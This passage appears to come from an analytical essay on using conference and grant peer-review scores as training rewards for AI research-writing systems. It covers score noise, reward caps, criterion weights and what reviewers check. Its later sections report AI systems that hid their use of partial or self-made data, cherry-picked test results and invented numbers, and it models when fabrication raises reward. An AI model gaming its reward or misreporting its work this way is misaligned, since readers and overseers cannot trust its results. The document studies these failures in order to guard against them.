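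The third objection is that acceptance brings citations, because more people read papers from well-known conferences. This cannot explain the low correlation among accepted papers, since they all appeared at NeurIPS. But it might inflate the correlation among rejected papers if those with better scores were later published in more prominent venues. Of the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 appeared at other venues, including 72 at the AI conference AAAI and 33 at ICML, while 177 remained only on the preprint server arXiv.

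The venue probably has only a modest effect on citations. Church and colleagues studied 3,710 computational linguistics papers from 2016 and found that publication at ACL, the field's main conference, correlated with citations at 0.14 at most in any year from 2016 to 2019. Even that correlation combines the benefit of publication there with the reviewers' ability to pick papers that would have been well cited anyway.

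Two comparisons from journals also suggest that reviewers can recognize weaker papers. Matt Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes work by Card and DellaVigna on economics journals, where authors usually post drafts before publication. Even among papers that a journal rejected, those with better reviews later got more citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that later published them. The rejected manuscripts got 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in their new journal, although both had the benefit of appearing there.

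### Medical papers and research grants

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published somewhere. Papers with lower reviewer scores got fewer citations, whether or not the journals had accepted them. Yet the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers.

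The three journals published only 62 of the 808 manuscripts. If they had picked 62 at random, they would still have missed all of the 14 most cited papers about a third of the time. The result suggests that the journals were no better than chance at finding the most cited papers, but not that they were biased against them. It is also weak evidence about reviewers' scores, because editors at one or more of the journals had rejected 12 of the 15 most cited papers without sending them for review.

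Research grants provide the best evidence against the threshold view. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile score, with 0 the best. The largest analysis of these scores covers 137,215 grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008, and controls for the year, the field and the applicant's record. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. Contrary to the threshold view, the relationship was steepest among the applications with the best scores, and reviewers showed no particular ability to screen out projects that would produce little-cited papers.

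Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now funds few applications with worse scores. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant with above-median citations had a better score than one with fewer citations only 54% of the time. Grants at percentiles 0 to 2 got more citations than the rest, but from percentiles 3 to 20, scores hardly predicted citations. Even among the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

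These analyses are compatible because grants vary so much in their results that those with better scores can do noticeably better on average, even if the scores are nearly useless for choosing between two grants. An explained variance of 1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, close to the figures for accepted conference papers. Fang and colleagues also narrowed the range of scores, so the pilot-test objection applies to their analysis too.

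Both analyses cover only funded grants. Lindner and Nakamura found that about 15% of funded applications in 2007 and 2008 had been funded ahead of others with better scores. NIH staff pick the most promising of the weaker-scoring applications and often negotiate changes to them, which makes weak scores look less informative than they are. The results may not carry over to conferences, since an NIH percentile averages the votes of a whole committee and should be less noisy than the mean of three or four reviews.

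One study of papers also found that the highest review scores helped identify highly cited work. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) ranked 126 papers by their human review scores. The top ten included five of the 13 most cited papers, compared with one expected by chance. The sample is small, and an earlier version of the analysis, which used citation counts from another source, found a much weaker relationship between scores and citations.

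Scores can separate papers that are far apart in quality, and the very highest scores may identify some exceptional work, so the threshold view is too simple. But when two papers are both good enough to accept, a difference of a point or two is weak evidence about which is better.

### Scalar, pass/fail and capped rewards

A scalar reward uses the score itself, so an extra point is worth the same anywhere on the scale. Two alternatives still use low scores to identify weak papers but reduce the incentive to pursue very high scores. A pass/fail reward is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A capped reward equals the score up to a ceiling and stays at the ceiling for any higher score.

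Suppose a policy writes four drafts from one prompt, and they score 3, 5, 6 and 8. One common training method subtracts the average reward of the group from each draft's reward. It then makes drafts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, in proportion to the size of the result. With the pass mark and the cap both at 6, the results are:

| Draft | Score | Scalar | Pass/fail | Capped |
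|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| B | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | 8 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

The scalar reward is two points higher for D than for C, the same as the gap between B and A. The capped and pass/fail rewards each give C and D the same value. The capped reward still separates A from B, while pass/fail gives a hopeless draft and a near miss the same value.

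The difference grows as training proceeds. Once the policy's drafts score 6, 7, 8 and 9, the scalar reward still pushes it towards whatever earned the 9. The pass/fail and capped rewards are the same for all four drafts, so the policy learns nothing from them. Pass/fail has the same problem at the start of training, when drafts that score 2, 3, 4 and 5 all fail. The capped reward still differs between those drafts, so the policy can learn from them.

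In the 2014 score model, differences of opinion between reviewers give the mean of three scores a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. With a cut-off of 6, a draft whose long-run average is 6 would pass half the time, and one with an average of 7 would pass 94% of the time. A pass/fail reward based on these scores therefore gives the policy a strong incentive to improve a draft from 6 to 7, but almost none to improve it from 7 to 8. If the reward is instead the mean score capped at 6, going from 6 to 7 raises the expected reward by only about 0.24 points, compared with a full point for the uncapped scalar reward.

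Both alternatives discard any information in the highest scores. The NIH results suggest that this could be a serious loss if a few exceptional projects account for most of the value of research. A developer choosing one paper from a finished batch might reasonably take the highest-scoring one, since even weak evidence is better than none. The case for a cap is stronger in training, because the policy can keep changing its drafts to raise the score.

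The 2021 experiment suggests setting the cap no higher than the usual acceptance threshold, since committees agreed less, relative to chance, when the threshold was higher. Developers who train on preference pairs can apply the cap by discarding pairs in which both drafts score above it. In best-of-*n* selection, drafts that score above the cap are tied, so developers need another way to choose among them. Fang and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for grants, in which reviewers would identify the top 20% of applications and the NIH would choose among them at random or according to its own priorities.

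## Overall ratings and scores for separate criteria

A cap changes how much an extra point is worth, but the overall rating still combines correctness, importance and writing in one number, so two papers can both get a 6 for quite different reasons. Developers could use the criterion scores instead, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS now collect them. They would then have to decide how much each criterion counts. Reviewers currently decide this for themselves, and they don't all give the criteria the same weight.

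### How reviewers weigh the criteria

Reviewers convert scores for different qualities, such as novelty and sound methods, into a single rating. *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (Lee, 2015) calls this step commensuration. Reviewers weigh the qualities differently even with the same instructions.

Commensuration bias can mean that a reviewer departs from impartial weights for the criteria, out of personal taste or prejudice against an author. Lee is more interested in weights that keep science as a whole from reaching its goals. In this sense, a field can be biased even if all its reviewers are fair and agree with each other.

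Lee's main example for grants is a regression analysis of 32,546 applications to the NIH in 2010. With the other criterion scores held constant, a one-point change in the score for approach, which covers methods, was associated with a 6.7-point change in the overall score, compared with only 1.4 points for innovation. Lee notes that these numbers look odd on a nine-point scale. The likely explanation is that the NIH multiplies its final scores by ten, which would not affect the ratio of almost five to one between approach and innovation.

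Whether this ratio is a bias depends on how much innovation should count. Lee argues that it should count for more, because the NIH says it wants to foster creative discoveries. Innovative projects may also lose points for approach. In a survey of 288 reviewers for an NIH programme that funds pioneering work, reviewers associated the most innovative projects with unproven or difficult methods. Training a policy on such ratings would tend to favour safe projects with familiar methods. Lee cites evidence that human applicants already play down the more radical parts of their proposals.

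Using criterion scores would let a developer change these weights, but would not remove bias already in the scores. *NIH Peer Review* reports that criterion scores completely account for racial disparities in the NIH's overall scores, so the disparities were present before reviewers combined the criteria. There is also not always a neutral way to combine them. *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Heesen, 2022) uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual judgments into a collective one, to argue that grant reviewers often cannot avoid commensuration bias.

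### Learning the weights from past reviews

The organizers of AAAI 2013 tried to set the weights themselves. They wanted to favour exciting but imperfect papers over safe ones, so they had reviewers score eight criteria from 1 to 6 and told them how to turn the scores into a recommendation. A paper with a 5 or 6 on any criterion and no 1s was to get a "strong accept". Taken literally, this rule covered a paper that was clearly written but below average on every other criterion. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

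Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, who describe this episode, propose learning the rule from the reviews. They assume that each reviewer has a personal rule for turning criterion scores into an overall rating, and that the rule is monotonic, meaning that a paper with scores at least as high on every criterion never gets a lower rating. Most reviewers rate too few papers for anyone to estimate their personal rules, so Noothigattu and colleagues fit one monotonic function *f* to everyone's reviews. If reviewer *i* gives paper *a* the criterion scores *x_ia* and the overall rating *y_ia*, they choose the *f* that minimizes

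$$\left\{\sum_i\left[\sum_a |y_{ia}-f(x_{ia})|^p\right]^{q/p}\right\}^{1/q}$$

The inner sum adds up the errors on one reviewer's papers, and the outer sum combines these totals across reviewers. A larger *p* gives more weight to a reviewer's biggest errors, and a larger *q* gives more weight to the reviewers whom the function fits worst.

Nobody has a list of correct ratings that could settle the choice of *p* and *q*, so Noothigattu and colleagues set three requirements. If all reviewers give a paper the same rating, the function must give it that rating (consensus). If one paper's ratings, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as high as another's at every position, it must not get a lower result (efficiency). And no reviewer should be able to pull the results closer to their own opinion by misreporting it (strategyproofness). Their main theorem is that only *p* = *q* = 1, which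 minimizes the sum of absolute errors, meets all three.

Minimizing squared errors, for instance, is not strategyproof. If two reviewers rate a paper 1 and 0, the fitted rating is 0.5, but the first reviewer can raise it to 1 by reporting a 2. With *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, efficiency fails. Suppose three reviewers give one paper 2, 0 and 0, and give another 0, 1 and 0. The fitted ratings are 0.25 and 0.30, so the first paper gets the lower fitted rating despite having the better set of ratings.

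The theorem applies only to a simplified case, in which every reviewer rates every paper and all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores. The best fit is then the median of the overall ratings. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) points out that the criterion scores then make no difference to the result. It also objects that a median can miss obvious differences, since ratings of 8, 8, 3 and 8 produce the same result as 8, 8, 9 and 8. If the reviewer who gave the 3 had found a fatal error, a reward based on the median would be just as high as if nobody had found it.

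Barceló and colleagues prove that when reviewers' criterion scores differ, as they do in practice, the method is no longer strategyproof and tiny changes in the data can make its results jump. Strategic reviewers matter little to a developer who trains on old reviews, but the jumps could make a reward unstable. The organizers of AAAI 2022 had used the method more cautiously, to flag reviews whose overall rating did not seem to fit the criterion scores.

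Noothigattu and colleagues applied their method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another large AI conference, where reviewers scored five criteria from 1 to 10. Technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear effect on the overall rating. Writing and relevance mattered only at the extremes, where very bad writing lowered the rating a lot and excellent writing raised it. A policy rewarded with this function would gain little by making adequate prose slightly better.

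When they ranked the papers by their fitted ratings and accepted as many as IJCAI had, 79.2% of their choices matched IJCAI's. Different weights do not explain all of the mismatches, because the real decisions also involved discussion and judgment that no formula captures.

The function that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted missed a reviewer's overall rating by 0.47 points on average. In the 2014 NeurIPS model, individual opinion has a standard deviation of 1.13 points, which corresponds to an average deviation of about 0.9. The conferences differ, and the 0.47 is probably too low because it was measured on the same reviews used for fitting. Still, the comparison suggests that reviewers disagree more about how sound or significant a paper is than about how much soundness and significance should count. If so, using the same weights for every reviewer would leave most of the noise.

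### Halo effects

The small error could also reflect a halo effect, in which a person's general impression of something influences their ratings of its separate qualities. Reviewers who like a paper may score it generously on everything, or may settle on an overall rating and then pick criterion scores to justify it. In either case, the criterion scores would predict the overall rating well but add little information beyond it.

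The amount of separate information depends on how strongly the scores correlate. If *m* criterion scores have equal variances and each pair correlates at *r*, their average is as noisy as the average of

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent scores. Four criteria that correlate at 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, are worth about 1.4 independent scores.

A high correlation between scores for different criteria may come from a halo effect, or from careful researchers both running better experiments and writing more clearly. A better test would be to change one quality of a paper, such as its prose, and see whether the scores for other qualities also change. At IJCAI, the most common score was 8 for relevance, 7 for writing, 6 for originality and technical quality, and 5 for significance. Reviewers clearly used the scales differently, but this does not rule out a halo effect,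 because the scores could still rise and fall together.

### Impact and confidence scores at NeurIPS 2014

Besides giving an overall rating, NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 answered yes or no to whether a paper could have a major impact on part of the field. According to the form, this answer could differ from the overall rating, for example when a flawed paper opened up a new direction. Reviewers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Cortes and Lawrence compared both scores with the later citations of accepted papers. For the duplicated papers, they also compared the two committees' scores. The last column below gives the estimated correlation between single reviewers, assuming three per committee.

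| Score | Correlation with citations | Correlation between committees | Estimate for single reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Impact | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The committees agreed most about the overall rating, which had the weakest relationship with citations. Range restriction affects the overall rating more than the other two scores, which biases the comparison slightly against it. The comparison is also biased against the impact score, since a yes-or-no answer records less information than a ten-point scale. The difference between 0.16 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

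Confidence surprisingly predicts citations, even though reviewers are rating their own certainty and not the paper. Two separate committees tended to be confident about the same papers, so confidence must partly depend on the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that the reason is clarity, which could make reviewers more certain and also lead more people to cite the work. A popular topic could have the same effect, since more reviewers know it well and more researchers might cite a paper on it.

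Confidence is not a good reward under either explanation. If it reflects clarity, a policy could raise it by improving only the writing, and if it reflects topic, by choosing popular subjects. The impact score is closer to what a developer wants, but individual reviewers hardly agree on it.

Cortes and Lawrence recommend that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the program committee decide how to combine the scores. This would stop differences in how reviewers weight the criteria from affecting the ranking, although reviewers would still disagree about the score for each criterion.

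### Separate reward models in LDC

*LDC* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to propose research ideas, each with a method and an experiment plan. It used separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, trained on 3,271 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024.

Only some of the training labels came from reviewers. For 2023, Li and colleagues took novelty scores from the reviews. Reviewers didn't score novelty in 2024, so they had the language model Llama 3 assign scores from the paper's title, abstract and related work and the review comments. Reviewers didn't score feasibility or effectiveness in either year, so Llama 3 supplied all of those labels. It based feasibility mainly on the methods and experimental set-up, and effectiveness mainly on the reported results and the reviewers' comments on those results.

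The definitions also differ from those on review forms. An idea is feasible if someone could carry it out in one or two months with limited computing power, so an ambitious project scores badly. Effectiveness is the chance that the idea will improve results on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing methods, so an accurate study that found no improvement would presumably score badly too. None of the three scores measures whether a paper's claims are true, and an idea without results has few claims to check.

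To test the reward models, Li and colleagues had three experts rate each of 90 new ideas. The reward models' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.74 for novelty, 0.77 for effectiveness and 0.83 for feasibility. These correlations are high, but the ideas came from three versions of the system that differed in quality. Part of the correlation could come from distinguishing the versions, which would not help a reward model rank ideas from the same policy. The experts spent about three minutes on each evaluation and judged whether an idea seemed likely to work, without anyone running the experiments.

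Separate rewards show trade-offs that a single overall reward could hide. When Li and colleagues increased the setting that steers the system towards novelty from 1 to 4, the average novelty score rose from 6.4 to 7.3 and feasibility fell from 6.1 to 4.9.

For the largest model, adding controls for all three qualities raised GPT-4's average score for effectiveness (whether the idea would work) from 5.6 to 6.1. The experts' average for effectiveness fell from 5.5 to 5.4, although their averages rose for novelty (5.2 to 5.7) and feasibility (5.7 to 6.4). The experts rated ideas from only 30 papers, too few to rule out a small improvement in effectiveness.

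Li and colleagues trained the controls separately because they think that adding the rewards together causes problems. One of their arguments is that if a change to the model raises novelty and lowers feasibility by the same amount, the two effects cancel and training does not favor the change. That is not necessarily a fault, since the change is no improvement if the two qualities matter equally. Their stronger argument is that adding the rewards can put balanced ideas at a disadvantage. For example, if three ideas score 8 and 2, 4.5 and 4.5, and 2 and 8 for novelty and feasibility, no weighted average ranks the balanced idea first, because one of the lopsided ideas always gets at least 5, so a developer who wants balanced ideas needs a different rule.

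### Weighted sums, minimums and floors

The choice of rule matters most when some criteria are easier to raise than others. Suppose that a policy's drafts start with scores of 2 out of 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and that the reward is

$$R = 0.4\,S + 0.2\,P + 0.4\,C$$

Presentation has only half the weight of the other criteria, but it is much cheaper to improve. Say that raising it by a point takes one unit of training effort, compared with four for contribution and eight for soundness. A unit of effort then raises the reward by 0.2 if it goes into presentation, 0.1 if it goes into contribution and 0.05 if it goes into soundness. With ten units available, the best result under each rule is:

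| Rule | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Minimum of the three scores | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Weighted sum with a soundness floor of 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |

Under the weighted sum, presentation and contribution reach their maximum and soundness does not change. Giving soundness more weight would help only if it had at least eight times the weight of presentation, the point at which a unit of effort on either would raise the sum equally.

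If the reward is the lowest of the three scores, a higher score elsewhere cannot make up for weak soundness, so the policy has to improve all three. But this gives presentation the same importance as soundness. The minimum is also sensitive to noise, because one score that is low by chance determines the whole reward.

A floor is more selective. In the example, a draft earns the weighted sum only if its soundness score is at least 3, and otherwise gets a fixed low reward. Most of the effort then has to go into soundness. As with a pass/fail reward, the policy learns nothing while every draft is below the floor. One solution is to give drafts below the floor a reward equal to half their soundness score. They would earn less than 1.5, while any draft that meets the floor earns at least 1.8, and small improvements in soundness would still raise the reward.

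All of this assumes that the soundness score depends only on soundness. Suppose instead that a halo effect adds a quarter of a point to the soundness score for each extra point of presentation. Raising presentation from 2 to 4 then raises the soundness score from 2 to 2.5 without any change to the research. The policy needs only half a point of real improvement to reach the floor of 3, and can put the effort it saves into contribution. The draft then meets the floor with a true soundness of 2.5. A floor is therefore useful only if better writing cannot raise the score it applies to by much.

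### The case for the overall rating

No form can list everything that matters about a paper. The same mistake may be trivial in one paper and fatal in another, depending on which claims rely on it. The experiments may each be well designed but together fail to support the conclusion. A reviewer can account for such things in an overall rating without fitting them under a heading. The IJCAI results suggest that reviewers also combine criteria more sensibly than a weighted sum would, since they mark down unreadable papers but give little credit for small differences in style. The organizers of AAAI 2013 tried unsuccessfully to write a better rule.

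The overall rating is also more practical to use. It was the most consistent of the three NeurIPS scores in 2014, and it appears on the forms every year, whereas the separate criteria change. Li and colleagues had to use a language model's labels partly because the novelty scores they needed existed for only one of their two years. Cortes and Lawrence's proposal would require a reward model that gives a separate score for each quality. Such a model is not hard to build, since the one in CycleResearcher already produces scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, but Weng and colleagues used only the overall ratings as the reward.

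A developer can combine the overall rating with scores for separate criteria. The reward could be the overall rating, capped near the acceptance threshold, with a minimum soundness score. This keeps the reviewer's broader judgment, avoids setting a weight for every criterion, and prevents good presentation from making up for low soundness. It also makes the soundness score more important than it is at a conference, where an area chair can read the comments behind it.

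## What reviewers check and what they take on trust

A minimum soundness score is useful only if reviewers notice when a paper is unsound, and they normally read the paper without repeating any of the work. Medical researchers have given reviewers papers with deliberate errors to measure how many they catch. For machine learning, the evidence comes from review forms, the duplicated NeurIPS reviews and a study of AI systems that write papers.

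### Errors planted in medical papers

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, tested 607 of its reviewers on three papers with deliberate errors. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes the trial, which mainly tested reviewer training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyses which errors the reviewers found.

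The papers were real reports of randomized trials, which assign participants to groups by chance. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. Reviewers knew the papers were part of a study but received the journal's usual guidance.

On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29% to 33%). They most often noticed biased randomization, in which something other than chance influenced who joined which group. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

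Some reviewers found far more errors than others. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors found in the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally good at spotting errors, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 1.4. Some must have been more thorough, or known more about trials.

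After the first paper, one randomly chosen group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group had no training. Reviewers got the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 | Major errors found in paper 3 | Recommended rejecting paper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
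| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper, but even the best group missed nearly two-thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the first paper's results and for multiple comparisons. Short courses do not seem to have achieved much more in other trials. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not affect review quality, though results varied widely between trials. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

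It is also unclear whether developers could get better checking by choosing more qualified reviewers. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier research linking long training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviews. But *Peer Review*, an overview of how journals use the process, describes a study in which no type of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed.

The *BMJ* figures may understate what reviewers can do. Some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to condemn the paper, and some may have made less effort because the exercise was artificial. Others discovered that the papers came from published articles, and either assumed they were good or looked harder for errors. Schroter and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other kinds of study.

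### One error or nine

Most of the *BMJ* reviewers recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right decision for such poor papers. Even the untrained reviewers, who found only about two of the nine major errors in the second paper, recommended rejecting it 76% of the time. So a reviewer can miss most of the errors in a very bad paper and still give it the low score it deserves.

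Papers with a single fatal error are harder for reviewers to catch. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding the error, independently of the others, three reviewers will all miss it 36% of the time and four will all miss it 25% of the time. If each has only a 10% chance, those figures rise to 73% and 66%. A policy that learns to avoid obvious mistakes will produce more papers like these, whose few remaining faults are hard to see.

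Whole committees sometimes miss fatal flaws, which Beygelzimer and colleagues define as errors in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected four papers for such flaws after one committee had accepted them. The two sets of committees made 401 decisions to accept in total, so about 1% of these were for papers with a known fatal flaw. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and NeurIPS accepted the papers on conditions that both committees set. The true share of flawed papers is probably higher than 1%, since the experiment could not reveal errors that both committees missed.

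Less careful reviewers also seem to give more favorable reviews. *BMJ* reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who continued (2.11 compared with 2.67), and fewer of them had recommended rejection (58% compared with 70%). Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the 2014 NeurIPS deadline were shorter and less confident, and gave higher scores. Neither comparison proves that a lack of checking raised the scores, but missing an error would tend to raise a score. A dataset of past reviews will include some high ratings from people who did not look closely.

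### How closely machine learning reviewers look

On the current NeurIPS review form, as in 2014, reviewers can call themselves "fairly confident" without having carefully checked the mathematics and other details. In 2014, even the highest confidence level meant only that reviewers were certain of their evaluation and knew the literature very well. By 2021, NeurIPS had added careful checking to the definition of that level. An average of the overall ratings gives a 7 from a reviewer who worked through the proof the same weight as a 7 from one who skipped it.

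The 2014 instructions also told reviewers to consider whether authors were "careful (and honest)" about their work's strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer can see which weaknesses the authors admit, but not those they leave out. The instructions treated reproducibility as part of clarity and said that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results. A reviewer can judge this by reading alone, so a detailed description of an experiment that nobody ran could meet the standard.

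Reviewers have little time for more than reading. In the *BMJ* trial, reviews took an average of 117 minutes with training and 109 minutes without it. NeurIPS reviewers may work at a different pace, but most of them had four papers to review in 2014, which would take more than seven hours at the *BMJ* pace. In two hours, a reviewer can read a conference paper closely and follow a short proof, but can't install the paper's software, obtain the data and repeat a training run that may have taken days.

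Authors often put their code and longer proofs in the supplementary material, which ICLR reviewers may skip. A fault there may not lower a paper's scores, even if the reviewers read all of the main text carefully.

### Checklists and artifact review

In 2021, NeurIPS began asking authors to complete a checklist with each submission. Its questions include whether the claims in the abstract match the paper's contributions, whether the proofs are complete, and whether the authors provide the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results. Authors also state whether they report error bars, how they set up training and how much computing they used.

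Beygelzimer and colleagues filled in the checklist for their own report. They answered "no" to the question about code and data, because the data could identify people. They answered "yes" for error bars, but noted that one graph had none because there was no straightforward way to calculate them. Used this way, a checklist points readers to gaps they might have missed and makes authors consider what they ought to disclose.

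However, the answers are still the authors' own statements. A "yes" to the question about code means that some code exists, but it may not work or may not have produced the results. A language model can fill in the whole form without doing any of the work described. Checklists will therefore improve a reward only if the scorer compares the answers with the paper and the code. Reminding reviewers to do this may not be enough. Based on two studies of 421 manuscripts, Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their work.

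Some computer science conferences have a separate artifact evaluation committee, whose members try to run the authors' software and reproduce the main results. These committees usually start work after the conference has accepted a paper, so their findings do not affect the review scores or a model trained on those scores.

### Three levels of checking

Someone checking an experimental paper can compare its claims with its reported results, which requires only the paper. They can also read the code to confirm that it carries out the experiment the paper describes, with the same data and measures, or run the code to see whether it works and produces the reported numbers.

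These checks detect different faults. The table shows five papers that are equally well written and report the same improvement.

| Paper | Claims against results | Results against code | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound experiment, honestly reported | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Abstract claims more than the results show | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Code uses a smaller dataset than the paper describes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
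| Plausible code, invented results | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Best of ten experiments, reported as the only one | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A scorer who only compares the claims with the results cannot tell the sound paper from the last three. All four receive the same reward, so training does not favour the real experiment over the invented one. Reading the code would reveal the smaller dataset but not the invented numbers. Running the code would reveal the invented numbers, but the program that used the smaller dataset would still reproduce its reported results, so developers cannot rely on a successful run alone.

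Conference reviewers mostly compare claims with results, and readers do not reliably spot even contradictions within a paper. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarizes an editorial that describes a test of this. In the test, 260 people read a clinical trial report with 39 discrepancies (pairs of statements or results that could not both be true) and missed 95% of them.

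### Judging AI-written papers with and without the code

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined faults of this kind in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in its training data. The systems had to develop a method for classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. For example, a rule might accept a sequence only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red.

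Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems used the answers in the test data. They made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. Neither system cheated in this way, but both sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data provided, and did not mention this in their papers. A reader would assume that the reported accuracy was for the full dataset.

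In another experiment, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets for testing their methods. They tended to choose datasets on which earlier methods had done well, or took the first few on the list. A reviewer who sees only the four chosen datasets can't tell whether they are representative.

The systems also chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test set. They favoured strong test results even when the same method had done poorly on the training data or on the validation data, which researchers set aside for making such choices. This inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose ten versions of a method all have a true accuracy of 80%. On a test set of 1,000 examples, each measured accuracy varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 82% on average. Running the code would reproduce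 that score, so a reader would need a record of the other nine attempts to see that it is partly luck.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such faults. Given only the finished paper, it correctly judged whether a fault was present 51% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With the code and the logs of what the system did at each step, its accuracy rose to 74% and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The logs helped most with faults in the choice of datasets, measures and reported results. The code helped reveal implementation mistakes and differences between the evaluation and its description.

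This comparison does not measure how well human experts would do, and they might notice oddities that the model missed. But much of the relevant evidence was not in the paper, and even a more careful reader cannot recover a failed run that the paper never mentions. The result matters for automated reviewers because, as Luo and colleagues note, they also judge only the final paper. Luo and colleagues also cite research in which current language models struggled to reliably identify errors in scientific manuscripts. Even with access to the code and logs, about a quarter of the model's judgments were wrong.

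### When inventing results raises the reward

Imperfect checking can still discourage fabrication if reviewers have a reasonable chance of catching it. Suppose that an invented result adds *g* points to the rating of a reviewer who believes it, but costs *d* points if the reviewer finds out, which happens with probability *p*. Compared with an honest paper, the expected change in the rating is

$$(1-p)\,g-p\,d$$

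This is positive whenever *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *d*). If *g* is 1 and *d* is 4, inventing the result raises the expected reward as long as reviewers would catch it less than 20% of the time. At 29%, the detection rate for the average major error in the first *BMJ* paper, the policy would lose 0.45 points on average. But a careful reader could find the *BMJ* errors in the text, while nothing in the text reveals an invented number in a consistent table, so reviewers may almost never catch it. If they catch it 2% of the time, the policy gains 0.9 points on average.

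When the reward is the reviewers' mean rating, adding reviewers makes it less noisy but doesn't change how much fabrication is expected to raise it, because the expected change is the same for each reviewer. Discussion among reviewers could reduce the gain, since one who discovers the fabrication can tell the others.

If drafts with more impressive numbers get higher ratings, training will make such drafts more likely, whether the numbers come from a real improvement, come from a lucky run or, as in CycleResearcher's training, were made up by the policy. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Training can also favor leaving out awkward details, because a draft that discloses the use of only part of a dataset gives reviewers something to criticize.

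### Authors with reputations to lose

Defenders of peer review can reply that it was designed for authors with reputations to lose. Reviewers could reasonably assume that such authors had run the experiments they described, and concentrate on whether the methods and conclusions made sense. On this view, treating every paper as a possible fraud would waste reviewers' time, and reviewers have not failed just because they did not rerun the code.

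This deterrent can be strong even when reviewers check very little. Besides the risk of being caught in review, a human author faces some probability *q* that someone will expose the fabrication after publication, at a cost *L* to the author's career. The expected gain is then

$$(1-p)\,g-p\,d-q\,L$$

If the gain *g* is 1 point and losing their reputation would be as bad for the author as losing 100 points, a 2% chance of exposure outweighs the gain, even if reviewers never catch anyone. This risk gives reviewers some reason to trust most authors on what they cannot see, but it does not prevent all fraud. *Peer Review* gives the example of Hwang Woo-Suk, who published two fraudulent papers about stem cells in *Science*.

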